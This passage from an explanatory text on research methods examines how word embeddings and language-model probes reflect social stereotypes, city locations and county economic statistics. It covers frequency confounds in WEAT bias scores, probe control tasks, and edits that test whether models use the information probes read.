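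Most of the difference came from how widely the survey answers were spread. The more the 57 averages differed on a dimension, the better the embeddings matched them, with a correlation of 0.91. Respondents placed some of the 57 at each end of the gender scale. Their estimates of the percentage who are Black covered a narrower range, and the highest average, for "criminal", was only 47.3%. A measurement that is typically off by 10 points will nearly always put two people in the right order if they are 60 points apart, but it will do little better than chance if they are 2 points apart.

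The finding therefore depends partly on the choice of words. Twelve of the 57, including "sister" and "guy", have a gender as part of their meaning. Joseph and Morgan point out that a list of heavily racialised identities with no particular gender might reverse the result. Their study supports the conclusion that embeddings reproduce large differences better than small ones, but not that embeddings contain little about race.

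Individual beliefs followed the same pattern. With the best method for each dimension, the embeddings ordered 74.9% of all comparisons correctly, and almost all of those at the extremes. They placed "thug" and "criminal" correctly in perceived Blackness, but not "liberal". Embeddings are therefore least reliable in the middle of a scale, where researchers are also least likely to know the answer already.

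### A score for each city

If text reflects stereotypes, text from different places might show where prejudice is stronger. Surveys are expensive and often have few respondents in any one city, so a score computed from social media would be useful. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) built such a score in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* and showed why it was unreliable.

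They took 1.12 billion tweets from 2010 to 2014 and used location data to assign them to 214 American metropolitan areas. Most areas had too few tweets to train good embeddings from scratch, so they trained one word2vec model on a million tweets drawn equally from all areas, then continued training a separate copy for each area on 500,000 of its tweets. They ran the WEAT on each copy, using the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from Caliskan and colleagues. A higher score means white names are closer to pleasant words and Black names are closer to unpleasant ones. They repeated the procedure five times and averaged the scores.

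They then compared the scores with five measures for each area. Two came from people who had taken the race IAT online: their IAT results and how much more warmly they said they felt towards white than Black Americans. Two came from surveys of white residents about racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action. The fifth was residential segregation. The table shows the relationship between each measure and the WEAT score, with different factors held constant. A value of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect relationship.

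| Measure | Nothing held constant | Income, education, population, region | Share of residents who are Black | Share of name mentions that are Black names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Stated warmth gap | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| White residents' racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| White residents' opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
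| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All the figures in the first two columns of numbers are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. A researcher who had stopped after the second column would have had a publishable result, because the score was related to five independent measures and remained related to all of them after the usual controls.

The signs of the correlations should have caused concern, however. The score rises with the two measures from the IAT site, as one would expect, but falls with the other three. Where the score indicated more anti-Black tweets, white residents were *less* resentful and *less* opposed to affirmative action. This may be partly because the two surveys counted only white respondents, while the IAT figures average everyone who took the test and so probably fall where more of the test-takers are Black.

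Van Loon and colleagues trace the score to three facts:

1. People use positive words more often than negative ones.
2. Embedding algorithms tend to place frequent words near other frequent words, and rare words near rare ones. A rare name therefore ends up somewhat closer to unpleasant words than a common name does, even if nobody writes anything unpleasant about the people who have it.
3. Tweets mention Black names less often where fewer Black people live. The Black share of the population accounts for more than half of the variation in the Black share of name mentions.

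Together, these produce a high anti-Black score wherever few Black people live. The size of the Black population is also related to the attitudes and to segregation, so the score is related to them too.

Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency fully accounts for all five relationships, which is a little strong. Holding it constant cuts the figure for implicit bias from 0.23 to 0.06, but the figure for segregation only shrinks from −0.19 to −0.12, the same value it had with the ordinary controls. A figure that is no longer significant isn't necessarily zero, so the score may still contain some real signal, though the data don't show that it does.

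### A correct prediction for the wrong reason

In an invented example, people in four cities write about their Black and white neighbours in exactly the same way. The WEAT score depends only on how rare Black names are. Average IAT bias is lower in cities with a larger Black population, for reasons unrelated to tweets.

| City | Black names as a share of name mentions | WEAT score | Average IAT bias |
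|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| B | 10% | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| C | 20% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| D | 30% | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The score predicts bias perfectly, although the tweets contain no prejudice. Someone given only the score for a fifth city could correctly infer its bias, because both columns depend on who lives in the city.

A score like this can still be used for prediction if new cases come from the same country, platform and period. In van Loon and colleagues' data, though, it would help little. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation between areas. The score also added nothing significant to a simple count of names, and using a census table of the Black population would take less work than training 214 embeddings.

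The score fails completely as an explanation. If the mayor of City A read it as a measure of hostile talk and persuaded the platform to delete hostile posts, there would be nothing to delete, and the score would stay at 0.88. It also fails when conditions change. Suppose a television series with a hero called Jamal becomes popular in City A, and Black names rise from 4% to 20% of name mentions. The score drops to 0.40, the same as City C's, and the researcher reports that bias has fallen from 0.40 to 0.32, although nobody's attitude has changed. The error would be hard to notice because the score had been accurate every time before.

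This is an example of a likelihood ratio near 1. A high score is about as probable in an unprejudiced city with few Black residents as in a prejudiced one, so it does little to distinguish between them. The researcher wanted to measure opinion, but the score is decent evidence of how many Black people live in the city, which the census already records.

Researchers can't rely on controls to find such a problem, because they can only control for factors they think of. Van Loon and colleagues controlled for a fairly long list of factors, but it did not include the one that caused the problem.

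### Frequency in later work

A more general check is to remove the meaning from a text but keep the word frequencies. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, randomly reordered the words of a Wikipedia sample and trained new embeddings on the result. Each word is as common as before but no longer appears in its usual contexts, so any remaining pattern must come from frequency or the training procedure. At most 13% of one effect, the small number of dimensions in which neighbouring words vary, remained after shuffling. But 91% of another, the extent to which nearby words share the same neighbours, remained in one type of embedding. Quigley didn't test names, but Valentini and colleagues, who used the method earlier, found that cosine similarity still depends on frequency in embeddings of shuffled text. A researcher could run a WEAT on such embeddings and distrust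 any score that persisted.

The geometry of the embeddings is another possible source of error. Cosine similarity works well if vectors are spread evenly across directions, but in many models they point in similar directions. In GPT-2, pairs of vectors have an average cosine of 0.997. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) corrected for this by rescaling the space so that vectors vary equally in every direction, then repeated the ten tests of Caliskan and colleagues on seven models. Before the correction, GPT-2's vectors associated pleasant words more with weapons than with musical instruments. Afterwards, the association was stronger with instruments, as it is for people.

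Of the 70 results, 22 changed between significant and not significant. Twelve effects lost significance, eight of them in the tests of white and Black names. In one set of static embeddings, the effect for the longest list of names fell from 0.95 to 0.24, while the link between male names and careers changed little, from 1.72 to 1.63. This pattern would be expected if name frequency had inflated the race results, but Ono and colleagues didn't identify the cause. Two shorter race tests stayed significant in the static embeddings, with smaller effects, and all three race effects remained in one larger model, RoBERTa. The correction therefore doesn't show that all the associations with race were artefacts.

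Frequency still matters in newer models, including when researchers prompt them directly. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between two first names to fill a blank, collecting 300,000 answers. The models preferred popular names and white names, and popularity had more influence than race. Since names common among white Americans also tend to be common overall, a test that ignored popularity would count some of popularity's effect as racial bias.

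Frequent words may get a further advantage after a model has finished learning from text. Developers often then train the model against a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that all ten reward models it tested gave more common words higher scores for prompts about the best of something, and seven did for prompts about the worst, even after allowing for how positive the words were.

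Names that are equally frequent can still differ in how language models split them into tokens, the pieces of text the models process. "Emily" may be one token where "Emilee" is two. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register against the vocabularies of twelve models. Among the more common names, 47% of those associated with white voters were a single token in at least one model, compared with 18% of those associated with Black voters. Even after accounting for frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were 0.42 times as high for Black names as for white names. They then paired single-token names with split names from the same ethnic group and gender, matched on frequency and length. The models' internal scores for hiring, lending and similar decisions still differed systematically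 between the two kinds of name. The names may differ in other unobserved ways, so this doesn't prove that splitting is the cause, but a gap between Emily and Lakisha in a language model may have several explanations besides race.

### The group that writers leave unstated

Writers tend to leave out a person's group if they regard it as the norm, much as they leave out the colour of a yellow banana. They are more likely to write "male nurse" and "Black novelist" than "female nurse" or "white novelist". Linguists call the stated group marked and the other unmarked. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of image generators, cites experiments in which people who heard a generic masculine form tended to picture men, even when told to take it as referring to anyone.

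Language models reproduce this pattern when they describe people. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), models asked to describe themselves as members of various groups used words such as "heritage" and "culture" for people who were not white, defining them by their ethnicity. This was less common when the prompt indicated the group through a name or took the form of an interview, so the stereotype was partly a response to the label in the prompt.

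Any embedding test that compares "he" with "she" has a problem if one gender is treated as the default. The psychologists Bailey and Leshin argue that people think of women specifically as women but of men as people in general. If so, words for men will be near many topics that have nothing to do with men in particular. This may help explain why, in the historical embeddings of Garg and colleagues, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to words for men.

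Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, found a related effect across the whole vocabulary. They took human ratings of how concrete or abstract about 100,000 English words and phrases are, and used twelve models to measure how male or female each one's associations are. Abstract terms had more male associations in all twelve models, with an average correlation of −0.17 between maleness and concreteness. For single words the correlation was weak (−0.085), and controlling for word frequency barely changed it. For phrases, the frequency, length and grammatical type of their words explained about half of the link.

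The way people illustrate ideas may be part of the cause. Guilbeault and Desikan collected 11 million Google images for 40,000 of the words and found that pictures for abstract words were more likely to contain people. Since men outnumber women in online images, abstract words end up associated with men even if nobody believes that justice or knowledge is masculine. That can't be the whole explanation, because people asked what a word brings to mind also gave more male-associated answers for abstract words than for concrete ones.

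## Where cities are

Location is a simpler test of a model's associations than gender or race, because an atlas gives the location of every city and people's beliefs don't change it. In 2023 two researchers showed that a probe could read the approximate coordinates of thousands of places from a model's hidden states. Many people took this as evidence that the model contains a map of the world. Researchers later found much of the same map in static word embeddings, which raises the question of what a successful probe can show.

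### A map in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of 39,585 places from a database drawn from Wikipedia. The list included cities, lakes and buildings, and left out any place whose article had fewer than 5,000 views over three years. They gave each name to Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the name. They then fitted a linear probe, choosing the weights W that minimise

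‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A contains the hidden-state values for one place, and Y contains the latitudes and longitudes. The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit noise in the sample, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested the probe on places it had not seen and scored it by R², the share of the variation in coordinates that its predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average coordinates scores 0. The R² was 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, and 0.91 for the largest, with 70 billion. Probes for the year in which historical figures died reached 0.79 to 0.84. A more flexible, nonlinear probe scored only slightly higher. R² was lower for smaller areas, at 0.80 to 0.86 for places within the United States and 0.22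 to 0.36 for places within New York City.

The original version of the paper concluded that models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but rejected this conclusion because, he argued, something can correlate with space without representing it. The later version is more cautious and refers to the "basic ingredients" of a world model.

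Gurnee and Tegmark also pointed out that a probe could predict a city's latitude well even if the hidden state recorded only which country the city is in. Suppose the hidden state contains a separate on-off signal for each country. A probe could give the signal for France a weight of 46, the one for Japan 36 and the one for Brazil −10. It would then put Osaka at 36 degrees north, about one degree off, and Salvador at 10 degrees south, three degrees off. The probe would have learned these latitudes from the researchers' labels, and the hidden state would contain nothing about where any country is.

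Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by refitting the probe once for each country, leaving out all of that country's places. They scored each place by the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives 50%. For the largest model, the share was 7.1% with an ordinary split and 16.4% when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. The researchers called this weak evidence that the model has learned a layout of its own. They acknowledged that signals for groups other than countries could also produce the result.

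### The same places in static embeddings

In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz repeated the experiment with the same places, split and type of probe, but replaced the hidden states with static embeddings. The vector for a name such as "Columbia University" was the average of its words' vectors. Three public sets of embeddings gave R² values of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59. So word co-occurrence alone, without a language model processing the name, accounts for at least half of the variation in the places' locations.

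Averaging is crude because it gives every place called Victoria the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. It learns each vector from the words around links to the article and from the article's links with other articles. These vectors are also static, but each represents one identified place. The table compares results on the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. The within-country correlation measures how well the predictions order places inside the same country, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

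| Source of the numbers | R² (latitude / longitude) | Within-country correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words in the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector for the identified place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
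| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Static vectors match Pythia, a small language model, on R² and come within about 0.1 of Llama-2. The static vectors have an advantage because each is already matched to a specific place, while a language model has to work out which place a name refers to. The static vectors also come from Wikipedia, which supplied the list of places.

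The median errors give a different impression from R². Half of Llama-2's predictions are within 758 km of the true location, about the distance from London to Zurich. The static vectors have a median error of 2,448 km, nearly the distance from London to Moscow. Pythia's median error is half that of the static vectors even though its R² is the same. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can outweigh many good predictions. Pythia probably places most names fairly well and a few on the wrong side of the world, perhaps because it confuses places that share a name. A language model is still much better for estimating roughly where a typical place is.

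However, much of a high R² can come from getting the country right. Barenholtz scored a predictor that is told each place's country and gives every place in it the same average coordinates. It reached 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any language model, although it puts everything in Russia at a single point. Replacing each Llama-2 prediction with the average of the predictions for that country also raised its R², from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The differences that Llama-2's probe predicted between places in the same country therefore lowered its score overall.

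Dates work the same way. Predicting a historical figure's death year from the century alone gives an R² that rounds to 1.00, because the figures span nearly 2,800 years. No set of vectors put deaths within the same century in a meaningful order. Llama-2's probe had a median error of 95 years, which is small enough to separate Dante from Carl Sagan but too large to put Dante's contemporaries in order.

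Another result suggests that the language models contain more local geography than the table shows. Barenholtz removed everything from the hidden states that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, then fitted a new probe to what remained. The R² over the whole world fell to 0.01 or less, but the within-country correlations rose (from 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.55 and 0.53 for Llama-2). The first probe fitted the small distances within countries poorly because it also had to fit the large distances between them. Even the second probe accounts for only about 30% of the variation within countries.

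Barenholtz also checked which words have vectors closest to those of place names in each part of the world. Towards the east they include British spellings, such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred". Towards the west they include "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim", and in the south "mozambican", "madagascar" and "dengue". Thousands of such associations together give a rough location without any explicit coordinates.

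### Why nearby places get similar vectors

Karkada and colleagues explain mathematically why a map should appear. Their main assumption is that how often two words appear together depends only on the distance between the things they name, which they call translation symmetry. For example, January and March would be as strongly associated as June and August, because both pairs are two months apart.

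A simplified example shows why this produces a circle. Suppose the co-occurrence score is 1 for a month with itself, 0.87 for months one apart, 0.5 for two apart, 0 for three, −0.5 for four, −0.87 for five and −1 for six. (A negative score means that the words appear together less often than chance would predict.) An embedding program looks for vectors whose products, added up entry by entry as in cosine similarity, reproduce these scores. Two numbers per month are enough, if they are the month's position on a clock face:

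| Month | Across | Up | Product with January |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 |
| February | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| April | 0.87 | −0.50 | 0 |
| July | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1 |

The scores contain only the gaps between months, and nothing in the program specifies that the year is a cycle. The circle follows from the identity cos(a − b) = cos a · cos b + sin a · sin b. The left side is a score that depends only on the gap between two months, and the right side is the dot product of two points on a circle.

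In the Wikipedia text that Karkada and colleagues used, the scores fall off roughly exponentially with the gap, not exactly as a cosine. But any pattern that depends only on the gap is a sum of waves, some going round once a year, some twice, and so on. For an exponential fall-off, the wave that goes round n times has a size proportional to

1 / √(1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ is the time, in half-years, over which the association falls to 37% of its starting value. If σ is 1, the second wave is about half the size of the first and the third about a third. The slowest wave dominates, so the months look like a circle when plotted in two dimensions. In three dimensions the second wave bends the circle into the shape of a Pringles crisp.

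A map has two dimensions, and the largest waves on it are gradual changes across the whole area. Karkada and colleagues tested this on the 48 contiguous American states. They calculated what the vectors would look like if co-occurrence depended only on the distance between the centres of two states, and compared the result with word embeddings, a text embedding model and the hidden states of Gemma 2. The largest patterns agreed well, though the researchers had to leave out Gemma's largest, which reflected whether a state's name had two tokens, as "West Virginia" does. They also chose the two parameters of their formula by eye, so the comparison tests the shape of the patterns but not their size.

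A linear probe recovers latitude by adding waves together, just as enough sine waves can approximate a straight line. The probe's error shrinks as it uses more components, with diminishing returns. Halving the squared error takes about twice as many components on a timeline and about four times as many on a map.

The months still formed a circle after all the scores between them were deleted, because other seasonal words carry the same information. A table of co-occurrence scores for the 12 months and 100 seasonal words would have 112 × 112 = 12,544 entries. Only 144 of them, or 1.1%, would be for pairs of months, so changing those barely affects the dominant pattern. The error in the reconstructed circle fell as more seasonal words were added, but adding number words such as "one" and "seventeen" didn't restore the order of the months at all.

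Karkada and colleagues expect the same to hold for geography, although they ran the deletion test only on months. If they are right, two towns that no writer has ever mentioned together can get similar vectors because both appear near the same languages, rivers and crops. So checking that two names never appear in the same sentence doesn't rule out co-occurrence as the explanation.

The theory fits the world less well than it fits the American states. London and New York surely appear together more often than their distance alone would suggest. Barenholtz's results also suggest that associations between places drop sharply at national borders, since country membership accounts for nearly all of the predictive power. But the within-country correlations of about 0.5 are what we would expect if associations also weaken gradually with distance inside a country.

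### Ruling out easier explanations

A probe is a small model that learns from data, so it can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for one such reason, memorisation. They trained probes to label words by part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be a preposition, and trained the probes again. Only a probe that memorises each word separately can do well on random labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

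| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three are equally accurate on real labels, but the larger network would have done nearly as well on nonsense labels. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

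*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this test's assumption that random labels isolate what the probe itself can learn. The paper's probing method scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but its other experiments suggested the opposite.

Control tasks are also easier to pass for cities than for parts of speech. A word like "dog" turns up in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe can memorise its random label, but each city appears only once, so no probe can predict random coordinates for a city it has never seen. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the coordinates among the cities ten times and compared the probe's error on the real coordinates with its average error on the shuffled ones. If these errors were 1,000 km and 4,000 km respectively, the probe would have removed 75% of the control error.

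A probe for city locations could achieve high selectivity using only each place's country, because the control shuffles individual cities and so breaks up the countries too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode a property, which is too strong for cities. A stricter control would move whole countries, putting every French place where Japan is and every Japanese place in Brazil. If a probe learned this false map as well as the real one, the hidden states would contain country membership, and the probe would be learning where the countries are from its labels. A gap between the two scores would measure how much of the real layout the hidden states contain.

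A simple baseline, such as static embeddings, tests whether a much simpler method than a language model would have been enough. Such baselines can do surprisingly well even when researchers have tried to rule out simple explanations. In one study that Barenholtz re-examined, a language model wrote stories about characters with particular emotions, under instructions never to name the emotion or use a synonym, so that the study would find vectors for emotions rather than for words about them. On stories that a smaller model wrote to the same instructions, averaged word vectors were still enough to identify the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. A story about a man who faces arrest and whose wife has left him can avoid the word "desperate" and still use words associated with despair.

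Probes do worse when whole groups of places are left out of their training data than when random places are, as the test with missing countries showed. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, probes on every set of vectors did worse than giving all places the average coordinates. For Llama-2, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. The Llama-2 probe's median longitude error in the Americas was 152 degrees when they were left out, compared with 8 degrees over all places with random splits.

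Llama-2 could still have a map despite this result. If Karkada and colleagues are right, the map in the vectors is a curved sheet, and a straight line fitted to one part of a curve goes wrong further along it. A linear probe could fail on a continent left out of its training data even if the vectors placed that continent correctly relative to the others. The test does show that the probe needs labels from a region before it can place anything there. Llama-2 did slightly better with dates, with an R² of 0.19 when whole periods were left out, while two sets of word embeddings scored below zero.

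Probes for truth have failed in a similar way. Researchers have trained probes on a model's hidden states for true and false statements to try to detect when the model "believes" what it writes. Levinstein and Herrmann, whom Barenholtz cites, found that such probes did badly on simple negations of the kinds of statements they had been trained on. A probe that detected truth should have handled "Paris is not in Japan" as easily as "Paris is in France". Farquhar and colleagues found that probes trained without labels tended to detect whatever distinction was most prominent in the text, such as a character's opinion. In both cases, the probes had looked accurate on examples like those used to train them.

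A weak result from a linear probe doesn't mean that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a case in which a nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure better than linear ones in several languages. But more flexible probes bring back the risk of memorisation, and *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that researchers haven't agreed on how complex a probe should be. Reporting results from both linear and nonlinear probes, as that paper does, seems a sensible compromise.

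### Whether the model uses the map

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Suppose the neurons in a person's brain differ slightly in colour, and the differences happen to match some relation in the world. An observer who knew about the match could read the relation off the colours. The brain would still not represent the relation, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons.

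To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change that information inside the model and see whether the output changes. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes a scale of claims from extracting a correlated signal to steering the model by editing that signal. Gurnee and Tegmark moved toward the steering end by editing single neurons that respond to location or date. When they fixed a date neuron in the smallest Llama-2 at various values, the model changed its predictions of the decade in which a song, a film and a book had come out. When they set a location neuron to zero, predictions got worse in phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe". They picked out the phrases with the largest losses, so these examples don't show how much the neuron matters in general.

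Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the hidden states of city names in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and had it complete sentences such as "Paris is located in the country of". Pushing the hidden state towards the city's true coordinates, as measured by a probe, raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while pushing it away lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. They suggest that the model was already using the information about as well as it could. Another possible explanation is that a large enough push in the wrong direction ruins a hidden state for any purpose. Random changes had no effect in a related experiment, which counts against that explanation, but they don't report the same check for the sentence completions.

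Their more convincing experiment moved Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil went up and those for Japan, China and South Korea went down, as they should if location affects the choice of country. The shift was too small to change the top answer. The scores also came from a classifier trained on the model's last layer, not from the model's own next-word predictions.

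*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports larger effects for the positions of objects relative to one another. It identifies directions in the hidden states that correspond to positions such as "above", and tests them by adding one just before the model answers where an object is. For "above", the answer matched the added direction in all 100 cases. However, an edit made that late might simply make the word "above" more likely, without changing any representation of the scene. A stronger test would change an early hidden state and then ask a question whose answer follows only from the new position.

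A third approach is to remove the information. Researchers repeatedly fit a probe and delete the direction it uses until no probe can find the property, then measure how much worse the model performs its task. If performance doesn't change, the model wasn't relying on anything that a probe of that kind could find.

Williams argues that even if a model's hidden states affect its output, that is not enough for them to represent the world. The model's success must also depend on how well its internal structure matches the world, not just the text. He imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that, for a while, hardly anyone notices. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed at naming the capital but succeeded at predicting what people write. He thinks which of these is the model's task depends on how developers trained it. Training to predict the next word rewards matching the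 text, but later training on human ratings can reward being right, and so could lead a model's hidden states to represent the world.

### Evidence about the model and evidence about places

People often confuse whether Llama-2 represents geography with whether its hidden states are evidence about geography. The first question is about how the model works, and the evidence on it comes mostly from experiments that edit hidden states. Researchers can answer the second, which is about the world, by checking the hidden states against an atlas.

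The second claim broadly holds even if co-occurrence explains the map. If nearby places have similar vectors because writers mention them with the same languages, crops and neighbours, the vectors are evidence of location, as tree rings are evidence of rainfall. A vector close to those of Peruvian towns is much more probable for a place in Peru than for one in Norway, so the likelihood ratio is high whether or not the model "represents" anything. Even a static embedding, which is only a table of numbers, places half of the test places within about 2,450 km of their true locations. The theory of Karkada and colleagues strengthens the case by giving a reason to expect the relation between vectors and location.

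Co-occurrence explains where the structure came from but not what the model does with it, so it weakens the first claim less than it seems to. Someone who learned European geography entirely from novels might still use it to plan a train journey. The explanation does undermine the inference from "a probe can read coordinates" to "the model contains a map", because the same inference would imply that a table of word vectors contains a map. Barenholtz makes this limited claim and doesn't argue that language models lack internal maps.

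The second claim also needs a qualification, because a probe's predictions depend on its labels as well as the vectors. In the example with weights of 46 for France and 36 for Japan, the vectors only identify the country a place is in, and the country's location comes from the researcher's atlas. The probe's failure on missing continents shows how much the labels contribute. On their own, the vectors are evidence that the text written about one place resembles the text written about others. To convert that resemblance into kilometres, a researcher needs thousands of places whose locations are already known, and the conversion works only for places like them. A researcher who wants to locate a place would do better to ask the model which country it is in and look the country up. If every answer were right, the country's average position would be more accurate than the probe's prediction.

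Some of the resemblance also reflects history more than distance. British spelling is a good sign that a place lies to the east, because it is common in writing about India and Australia. A probe that relied on it would tend to put a Jamaican town too far east. Like the tweets that seemed to measure prejudice, British spelling gives correct predictions on average but fails in identifiable cases. The predictions are also less reliable for obscure places. Llama-2's R² was about 0.70 for places without a vector in Wikipedia2Vec and about 0.89 for the rest.

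Vectors therefore reproduce large differences in location much better than small ones, as Joseph and Morgan found with surveys about people. Researchers use the same kind of probe for economic figures, where the groups are states, and for politicians' positions, where the groups are parties. Most people already know which states are rich and which party is further to the right, so the probe is only useful if it gets the order within a group right.

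## County statistics read from hidden states

Economic statistics are a harder test of a model's associations than locations, because they cover thousands of small places, many of which rarely appear in ordinary prose. In *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) tried to read such statistics from hidden states. On most statistics, their probe ranked US counties more accurately than the model's written answers did, and the margin was wide for obscure statistics. The probe may have recovered figures from the training text or inferred them from the kind of place each county is.

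### Two estimates from one prompt

The main dataset has nine statistics for 3,142 US counties in 2019, including population and the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. Four smaller datasets cover 401 German districts, 374 UK districts, 244 EU regions and 1,986 companies listed in the United States. The models' training text runs to 2023, so it could have included any of these figures.

Buckmann and colleagues prompted each model with "The {variable} in {region} in {year} was", with the blanks filled in, and extracted the number from its completion. Separately, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and fitted a ridge regression to it, the kind of penalised linear probe Gurnee and Tegmark used for coordinates. Most of the results come from Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

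The paper kept each state's counties together when splitting the data, so the probe wasn't trained on any counties from the states it was tested on and couldn't succeed just by learning which states are poor. It could still benefit, to a lesser extent, from similarities between states, since the hidden states for Mississippi's counties probably resemble those for Alabama's. The paper also doesn't compare the hidden states with static embeddings, which predicted locations surprisingly well, so it doesn't show how much of the result requires a language model.

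The table gives the county results from *Revealing economic facts*. The score is a rank correlation, which ignores the size of the errors, so a model that doubled every county's unemployment rate would still score 1.

| Statistic | Probe on hidden states | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Life expectancy | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Median rent, two bedrooms | 0.75 | 0.60 |
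| Income per person | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GDP per person | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Mortgages 90 or more days overdue | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Population change over a year | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The written answers match or slightly beat the probe for population and unemployment, which journalists and encyclopaedias often report. The probe's advantage is largest for statistics that few people write about. The other datasets mostly follow the same pattern. For the share of German school leavers qualified for university, the probe scored 0.65 and the written answers 0.07. Neither method could order German districts by investment per employee.

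The probe also did better within most of the larger states, on every statistic tested except population. Too few counties had mortgage figures to test those. So the probe's advantage doesn't come only from telling rich states from poor ones, which was the main worry about the location probes.

In its written answers, Llama 3 8B reproduced the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, but its answers for other statistics bunched on a few values. Bunching tends to lower the rank correlation, because counties with the same answer have no order. The answers probably bunched because the model completes the sentence with a likely number, which for an unfamiliar statistic is a typical value. The probe's estimates were spread out, but they didn't reproduce exact figures.

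The probe improved consistently with model size, while the written answers improved less consistently. The probe was still ahead by an average of 0.16 for the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Inside-Out* (2025) found a similar gap on factual questions. In three models, a score computed from hidden states was better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones than any measure based on the models' output, by an average of 40% in relative terms.

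Buckmann and colleagues found that a probe on the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 32B beat the written answers of both Qwen 2.5 and QwQ, a version trained to reason at length before answering, on most county statistics. QwQ did much better than Qwen 2.5 on the three statistics where Qwen 2.5 was worst, but not consistently better overall. It produced a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for Qwen 2.5. When estimating overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, for example, its reasoning started from a national average and considered whether the county's economic problems and the recovery from Hurricane Sandy would change the figure.

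### What the labels contribute

The probe has an advantage over the written answers because it is trained on real figures. A model might represent a county as rural and full of small shops without associating such places with a high number of businesses per person. The probe's training labels would then supply that link, much as they supplied the latitude of France in the earlier example.

However, the probe needs few labels. With only 25 labelled places, it beat the written answers on most statistics across the five datasets, by an average of 0.05. Twenty-five examples can't determine 4,096 weights on their own, so the hidden states must already differ mainly along lines that matter for economic statistics, perhaps from rural to urban or from poor to rich. The probe then only has to learn whether a statistic rises or falls along those lines.

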